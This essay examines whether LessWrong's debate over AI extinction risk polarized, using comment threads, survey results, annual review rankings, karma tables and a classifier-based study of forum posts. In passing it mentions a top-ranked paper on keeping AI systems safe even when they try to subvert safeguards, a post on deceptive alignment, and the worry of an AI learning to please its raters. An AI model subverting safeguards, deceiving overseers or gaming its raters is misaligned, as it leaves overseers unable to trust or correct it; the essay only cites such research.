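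But people in the same thread resisted it. When the first commenter suggested reviving plans that people had rejected as too risky, Yudkowsky said he was much more cheerful about long shots that do no damage when they fail. Someone pointed out that a war would bring only a brief delay. One commenter warned that people who feared death enough might gamble on outcomes worse than extinction. Another had some doubts about the warning but upvoted it because they thought the forum needed people to push back.

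Despair is weak evidence of polarization, because a patient who gets a terminal diagnosis from a careful doctor also despairs. The comments show that some readers believed the forecast and suffered for it, which is a real harm if the forecast is wrong. It isn't clear from them whether those readers were persuaded by good arguments, bad ones, or trust in the forecaster.

### "Echo chamber" as a complaint

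Members made the charge themselves. When the 2023 census asked for the best and worst things about LessWrong, common answers for the worst included "echo chamber", arrogant people and community drama. The organizer listed the answers he remembered seeing often and did not count them, so the number of people who wrote "echo chamber" is unknown. It is also unclear which opinions they thought the forum was echoing. They could have meant its views on AI, its politics, or its general way of thinking.

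Respondents listed AI content among both the best and the worst things. They also rated, from 1 (no) to 10 (yes), whether it had been good for the world that the forum had become extremely heavy in AI alignment content over the previous three years. The average was 6.7, and about a quarter of the 452 respondents answered 5 or lower, so a sizeable minority had doubts about the change but remained members. This counts somewhat against the forum being a real echo chamber, since members of one would be unlikely to call it that. It is compatible with milder polarization, which people can notice while taking part in it.

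### Whether the optimists polarized too

The optimists are open to the same charge. Belrose and Pope published "AI is easy to control" on their own website, AI Optimism, and the project had a chat server for people who liked its outlook. Sunstein (2009) thought this kind of separation particularly dangerous because a separated group can discredit what outsiders know and think, and then nothing stops its views from becoming more extreme as members keep talking.

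The pessimists had smaller spaces of their own, such as the invited chats that MIRI published in 2021. The public sites also differed from each other. In August 2023 a writer posted *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* on both forums within about a minute. It later had 47 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and minus 32 on LessWrong. The essay was largely about consciousness and decision theory, and its title attacked someone many LessWrong readers admire, so the difference in scores reflects loyalty more than opinions about AI. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, posted that April, had 110 points on LessWrong.

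In his earlier essay, Sunstein gives an argument for separation. Mixed groups give the least weight to the views of low-status members, so a minority may need its own place to work out its case before the majority will listen. Optimists were a minority among LessWrong's best-known writers on AI, and Pope's first attempt to answer "AGI Ruin" had attracted little discussion there. A separate website may have let him and Belrose write without first answering every objection from LessWrong. The separation was also incomplete, since Soares, Byrnes and Marks answered the essay within weeks, and Belrose and Pope argued with them in public. The chat server is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have asked its members for their estimates before and after they joined.

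Each camp also had a general reason to discount the other. Yudkowsky suggested that people who found differences between evolution and AI training were rationalizing. Two years after the optimists' essay, Barnett and colleagues called the pessimists' theory unfalsifiable. Either criticism may be fair, but someone who fully accepts one has little reason to keep reading the other side.

The optimists' estimates moved as well. In March 2023 Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%, and the joint essay in November put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The drop is only four percentage points, but the odds fell from 1:19 to 1:99, a factor of about 5.2. A pessimist who went from 95% to 99% would have moved as far in the opposite direction. If both figures came from the same person and meant the same thing, that optimist would have become considerably more extreme in eight months,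 while spending more time with people who agreed with him.

Pope's 5% and the essay's 1% probably did not refer to the same outcome. Extinction is only one of the outcomes that people call doom, and the 1% left out disasters caused by misuse. Christiano's answers on a single day ranged from 11% to 46% depending on the outcome, a factor of about 6.9 in the odds, which is larger than the gap between Pope's figure and the essay's. Pope also wrote the essay with Belrose. If he had stayed at 5% and she had been at 0.2%, the geometric mean of their estimates would have been 1%. Optimists also gained some new evidence in 2023, when millions of people began using GPT-4 without catastrophe, though a pessimist would have expected that too. Pope could settle much of this by saying what probability he would have given in March for the outcome he estimated in November.

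## The case that the forum debated well

A group that is polarizing tends to ignore or punish members who disagree with it. LessWrong's public records offer a partial test of whether this happened there. Every post has a karma score and a comment count, and each year members vote on which posts from an earlier year mattered most. Yudkowsky's critics of 2022 did very well on these measures, and the optimists of 2023 did respectably but less well.

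### The annual reviews

In the yearly LessWrong Review, members nominate posts, review them, and then vote. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 579 of the 5,330 posts written in 2022 received nominations, and 168 reached the final vote in January 2024. Each of the 333 voters had 500 points to allocate. They could mark a post as good (1 point), important (4) or extremely important (9), or vote against it. The review of 2023 posts had 408 voters. The table counts each year's winner as first.

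| Post | Writer | Place |
|---|---|---|
| **2022 posts** | | |
| "AGI Ruin" | Yudkowsky | 1st |
| "Death with Dignity" | Yudkowsky | 2nd |
| "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" | Christiano | 3rd |
| "Reward is not the optimization target" | Turner | 5th |
| "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" | Grace | 18th |
| "A central AI alignment problem" | Soares | 43rd |
| "The shard theory of human values" | Pope and Turner | 49th |
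| **2023 posts** | | |
| "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough" | Yudkowsky | 6th |
| Reply to "AI is easy to control" | Byrnes | 55th |
| "My Objections" | Pope | 87th |
| "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn" | Pope | 127th |

Voters ranked Christiano's 27 disagreements just below the two posts that he and others were answering. *Vote in the LessWrong Review* said the vote would signal which posts were most important, so a voter could consistently give nine points to both "AGI Ruin" and the objections to it.

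Long-standing members dominated the result. The 121 voters with at least 1,000 karma cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes, and their votes counted triple, as they did until the following year's review. If their votes were, before tripling, as strong on average as everyone else's, they supplied about 79% of the total weight. They ranked Christiano third, Turner fifth and Grace eighteenth, even though one would expect them to be the members most loyal to the founder.

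The optimists' 2023 posts missed the top 50, which the forum displays as the best of the year. "AI is easy to control" is not in the results because Belrose and Pope had published it on their own site, but Byrnes's criticism of it came 55th. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, the organizers had begun multiplying each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, which is about 8 or 9 for most long-term users and as high as 14 for a few. This could have hurt posts that newcomers favoured, but it would not explain the difference from 2022, when established users also had extra weight.

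A simpler explanation is that Christiano was answering the most important post of the year, whereas "My Objections" answered a podcast interview. Voters may also have thought Pope's arguments weaker, or disliked his conclusion. The vote totals don't show which explanation is right. However, voters also ranked two other pieces that scrutinized Yudkowsky, which counts against the idea that they disliked Pope's conclusion. Barnett's note on an error in one of his books came 113th, and a comparison of his forecasts with Hanson's came 98th. First place went to a paper on keeping AI systems safe even if they are trying to subvert the safeguards, a subject that interests people with a wide range of estimates of AI risk.

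Pope's essay on evolution did better with judges outside the forum. In September 2023 it won the $50,000 first prize in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews contest, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. Open Philanthropy took AI risk seriously enough to fund work on it, and was still willing to pay for an attack on a prominent argument for that risk, though the prize does not show that the judges accepted Pope's conclusion.

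### What the karma scores show

The current karma and comment counts below come from four LessWrong topic indexes: *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)* for the April post, *Shard Theory* for the writing on that theory, *AI Risk Skepticism* for Grace's essay and "My Objections", and *Object-Level AI Risk Skepticism* for the other three.

| Post | Published | Karma | Comments | Date of count |
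|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Death with Dignity" | April 2022 | 354 | 545 | 18 June 2025 |
| "Reward is not the optimization target" | July 2022 | 385 | 128 | 24 March 2026 |
| "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI" (Pope) | August 2022 | 82 | 18 | 24 March 2026 |
| "The shard theory of human values" | September 2022 | 261 | 67 | 24 March 2026 |
| "Contra shard theory" (Soares) | October 2022 | 106 | 19 | 24 March 2026 |
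| "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" | October 2022 | 375 | 125 | 2 February 2026 |
| "Shard Theory in Nine Theses" (Chan) | December 2022 | 150 | 30 | 24 March 2026 |
| "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default" | February 2023 | 89 | 29 | 9 October 2025 |
| "My Objections" | March 2023 | 363 | 233 | 2 February 2026 |
| "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom" | April 2023 | 109 | 111 | 9 October 2025 |
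| "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" | February 2024 | 99 | 178 | 9 October 2025 |

Scores keep changing as new readers vote. "Reward is not the optimization target" had 378 points in November 2025, when someone copied the *Shard Theory* sequence, and 385 four months later. Small gaps between posts therefore mean little, including the nine-point lead that Pope's attack on Yudkowsky has over "Death with Dignity".

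Readers seem to upvote posts that they are glad to have read, whether or not they agree with them. Otherwise, the near-tie between those two posts would mean that readers believed both that doom was almost certain and that the case for it failed. An April Fools' post in which Turner announced "definitive confirmation" of shard theory has 170 points, more than Chan's careful appraisal of the same theory. Karma also doesn't match judgments of importance in the review. A long essay by Turner on why dividing alignment into "inner" and "outer" problems makes it harder has 141 points and came 13th, while "The shard theory of human values" has 261 and came 49th.

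The score is also a net figure. If every vote is worth three points, 33 upvotes and no downvotes make 99, and so do 60 upvotes and 27 downvotes. A score of 99 for the essay on counting arguments could therefore mean mild interest or a fierce split. People were probably arguing, because the essay has 1.8 comments per point of karma, while "Reward is not the optimization target" has about 0.3. The later optimist essays had fewer admirers than "My Objections", but readers still engaged with them.

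Specialists seem to have ranked the sceptical essays much as ordinary readers did. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate score from its own members' votes. In December 2024, the Alignment Forum's *Object-Level AI Risk Skepticism* listed Grace's essay at 91 points, "My Objections" at 79 and the counting essay at 24. Each figure is between 22% and 25% of the essay's LessWrong score the following October. Those ratios would probably differ more if professional researchers had been much more or less receptive to the optimists than the forum's amateurs were.

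The highest-scoring post in the shard theory index, "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector", reports an experiment in which Turner and his colleagues changed what a language model wrote by adding numbers to its internal activity. It has 441 points and came 18th in the 2023 review. Readers who doubted the theory could still check and use the result, which may be why the post did better than those about the theory itself.

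### Critics who knew the language

Hanson argued, in a passage Pope quoted at the start of "My Objections", that sceptical outsiders seldom learn a small group's private language. Learning it takes a long time, and people who already find the group's belief implausible reasonably expect to gain little from the effort. Instead they raise broad objections, such as that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. Insiders have heard these objections before and notice that they identify no particular mistake. Each side can then conclude that the other has not engaged.

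A critic from inside can show which step of an argument is weak and how much that matters. Suppose the case for doom has three steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, so the whole case is 73% likely. A broad objection might persuade a believer to lower that figure, but it doesn't show by how much. If a critic shows that the second step deserves only 30%, the total falls to 24%, and anyone who disagrees knows which step to defend.

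Pope went through the pessimists' ice cream example step by step and identified the reward as the step that developers can control. An outsider probably would not have known that ice cream mattered to anyone's view of AI.

At least half a dozen critics on LessWrong, among them Christiano, Ngo, Grace, Turner and Pope, knew the group's arguments well and rejected its main conclusion. Few subjects have such critics. But people who think the whole subject is silly rarely learn it well, so their objections are underrepresented even in a lively internal debate. Critics who do learn the group's arguments can also pick up some of its assumptions, for example that the arguments of a few theorists are the natural place to start.

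One comment on Christiano's reply is a further sign of healthy disagreement. The commenter had privately written a list of objections when "AGI Ruin" appeared, before seeing Christiano's, and found that the two lists had a lot in common. Two people reaching the same objections independently is better evidence of a weak argument than ten people repeating one critic. The comment also reflects less well on the forum, since the commenter had kept detailed objections private until a more famous researcher published his.

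### Complaints about the reception of critics

Some readers thought that "AGI Ruin" discouraged replies. One told Yudkowsky that most people, apart from Christiano and a few other regulars, would conclude that "they should just shut up because they're not you". Another agreed that many would take it that way, and said this was partly because people read posts for their social meaning. Scores and rankings can't be used to test this complaint, because it concerns people who never posted. The private list of objections is a small piece of evidence for it.

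Others complained about downvotes. In a 2023 thread, one user mocked another for walking into "an echo chamber of doom" and then complaining of censorship, and compared this to telling Mormon bishops that Joseph Smith was a fraud. They added that critics got fewer downvotes if they made their disagreement too vague to notice. Someone replied that for a while the forum's highest-scoring post had been Christiano's explanation of why he thought Yudkowsky was wrong. That is a good answer to the claim that the forum punishes disagreement as such, but a weaker one to the claim that it punishes disagreement from people with no standing, because Christiano was one of the most respected researchers in the field.

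A dispute over a series of long essays helps show whether readers were reacting to a writer's opinions or status. The writer complained that readers dismissed unfamiliar work from people without status while giving established names far more patience. Other users answered that the essays were very long, that the writer had used AI to help produce them, and that the main idea already had a name on the forum, "Moloch", meaning competition that leaves everyone worse off. The essays argued that competition *guarantees* human extinction by AI, which is at least as pessimistic as anything Yudkowsky had written, so readers were not objecting to optimism. Hanson's point fits better, since the writer had not learned the group's language and many readers would not translate the essays into it.

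The forum's rules make this harder for newcomers. Moderators check every first contribution before publishing it, and a new member's vote counts for less than a long-standing member's. An outside critic therefore has to satisfy the moderators, and then readers whose votes reflect the forum's existing tastes. These rules also keep out a lot of low-quality writing, which is their purpose. One user who accepted much of the essay writer's complaint still thought popularity was a better guide to truth on LessWrong than on any other site they knew, and doubted that it could be a perfect guide on any open forum.

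Critics have also complained that replies were thin. The best-known example is Yudkowsky's short answer to Pope. In another exchange, a writer said they had seen no serious public engagement with their ideas. The forum's head administrator, who had some sympathy with the writer's views, replied that he had written tens of thousands of words on the subject in comments and had not seen the writer engage with those. The two complaints could both be accurate, because LessWrong produces far more text than anyone can read, and the intended reader of a careful answer may never find it.

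To measure bias, someone would have to show similar readers the same essay with its conclusion reversed, or with a different author's name, and compare the votes. Without such a test, the complaints and rankings show only that some critics felt unwelcome and some received a lot of respect.

### Whether writers split into camps

The largest study of the debate covers 884 LessWrong posts tagged AI risk or alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release (30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023). Its researchers concluded that the forum had not broken into ideological camps, which would be good evidence against polarization if they were right.

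They began by reading a sample of posts and found two ways of writing about risk. Posts on "abstract" risk contain philosophical reasoning about future systems, such as a superintelligence that destroys humanity in pursuit of some other goal. Posts on "tangible" risk are about existing systems, especially how malicious people might use them.

To sort the rest, the researchers wrote 32 typical sentences for each kind and used a small language model to measure how similar each post was to every sentence. A post's score for each kind was

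score = 0.7 × (best match) + 0.3 × (average match)

and the higher score decided the label. The winning score also served as a measure of confidence. Three people checked 40 posts by hand and agreed on the right labels, and the classifier matched them on 85%. With so few posts, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. Any two of the human coders agreed only about 80% of the time, so the categories themselves are blurry.

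The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after, and chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large. Random labelling errors would tend to make the measured rise smaller than the true one. If the classifier mislabels 15% of each kind of post, the true shares were about 19% and 35%, a rise of about 16 points instead of the measured 11.

A systematic error could work in the other direction. One of the typical sentences for tangible risk says that people can jailbreak ChatGPT, which nobody could write about before its release. A 2023 post about superintelligence that mentioned ChatGPT in passing would therefore look a little more tangible than the same post a year earlier, so some of the measured rise may come from the new vocabulary. The main finding still seems likely to be right, since a forum that discusses AI would naturally discuss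 a famous new product. A smaller shift followed GPT-4's release in March 2023, but it disappeared when the researchers kept only the most confident labels.

Their claim about camps depends on how many authors wrote both kinds of post. They reported an overlap of 94% when they included posts with low confidence scores, and 2.3% when they counted only the most clearly classified posts. They took the first figure as evidence of a shared discussion and the second as evidence that only a few authors specialize.

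The 94% can't be a share of all authors. The forum had roughly 450 authors in this period, and even at the later rate of 39.5%, no more than about 350 of the 884 posts would be tangible. So even if nobody wrote two tangible posts, at most about four in five authors could have written one. The figure may count a single post toward both kinds when it scores reasonably well on each, or it may leave out authors with only one post. Either would make the overlap look larger.

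The 2.3% is just as hard to interpret. Suppose every author wrote exactly one post of each kind, which is as far from two camps as possible. If a strict threshold keeps a fraction q of the posts at random, the share of remaining authors who still have both posts is

q² / (1 − (1 − q)²) = q / (2 − q)

At q = 50% the overlap is 33%, and at q = 5% it is 2.6%. A strict threshold can therefore produce a tiny overlap even on a forum without camps, so the fall from 94% to 2.3% is poor evidence for either conclusion.

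The larger problem is that the study measured which kinds of risk people discussed, not how likely they thought disaster was. "AGI Ruin" and "My Objections" are both mostly about powerful future systems, so such a classifier would probably put them in the same group. An optimist and a pessimist who argued about superintelligence would count as part of the same discourse.

One member did see two sides in the dispute. In a review of Christiano's post for the 2022 Review, this member called them "Prosers" and "Poets". The first name comes from *prosaic alignment*, the attempt to align AI built with roughly today's methods. The reviewer considered Christiano a typical Proser and Yudkowsky more or less a Poet, and thought most people in the safety groups at AI companies were Prosers, while MIRI and agent foundations researchers leaned the other way. But the reviewer described the two names as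 opposite ends of a scale, so people could fall anywhere between them. The two sides also still read and reviewed each other's work on the same site, which the polarized groups in Sunstein's examples mostly do not do.

### Who changed their mind

Good debate should sometimes change people's minds, and this one did on particular points. In the comments under his own list, Christiano agreed that one of his claims was incorrect. He wrote that AI systems that were still worse than people in many ways probably would not make human alignment researchers obsolete. Pope corrected his misreading of Yudkowsky, and Turner accepted that some animal behaviour counts against shard theory.

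Changes in the overall estimate of danger are rarer, and Pope's is one of the best documented. When he finished his first degree in 2019, he worried that AI development would turn out badly, and he chose to study alignment. At Oregon State, he and the computer scientist Xiaoli Fern worked on a program that classified film reviews as positive or negative, looking for the smallest changes to a review that would reverse the result. According to the university's profile, this work reduced his fears. A pessimist could have drawn the opposite lesson, since changing a few words could reverse the program's classification.

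By March 2023 Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%. In the profile, dated February 2024, he put "pure AI doom" at less than 1% and said that many arguments made before there was any serious AI had turned out to be totally wrong. Because this figure is his alone, his estimate probably fell over those eleven months, and Belrose's influence on their joint essay does not explain the whole gap between 5% and 1%. But "pure" may exclude other outcomes that worry Pope, including a few organizations controlling AI, governments using it for censorship, and AI permanently freezing society's values. His answer to Christiano's broadest question, which covered outcomes like a permanent dystopia, might therefore be well above 1%.

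Other people moved in both directions. Carlsmith became more worried in 2022, while Krakovna and Turner became more hopeful. When they explained why, they mostly cited their own research or new AI systems, and seldom an opponent's post.

No leading writer on either side seems to have said publicly that the other side's arguments won them over. This is weaker evidence against the debate than it sounds, because a person can give up one premise and keep roughly the same estimate of the risk if other premises support it. Someone who accepted everything Pope wrote about evolution could still fear an AI that learns to please its raters, and someone who shared that fear could still expect developers to notice the problem in time. It is also hard to know how many less prominent readers changed their minds, since most of them never published an estimate.
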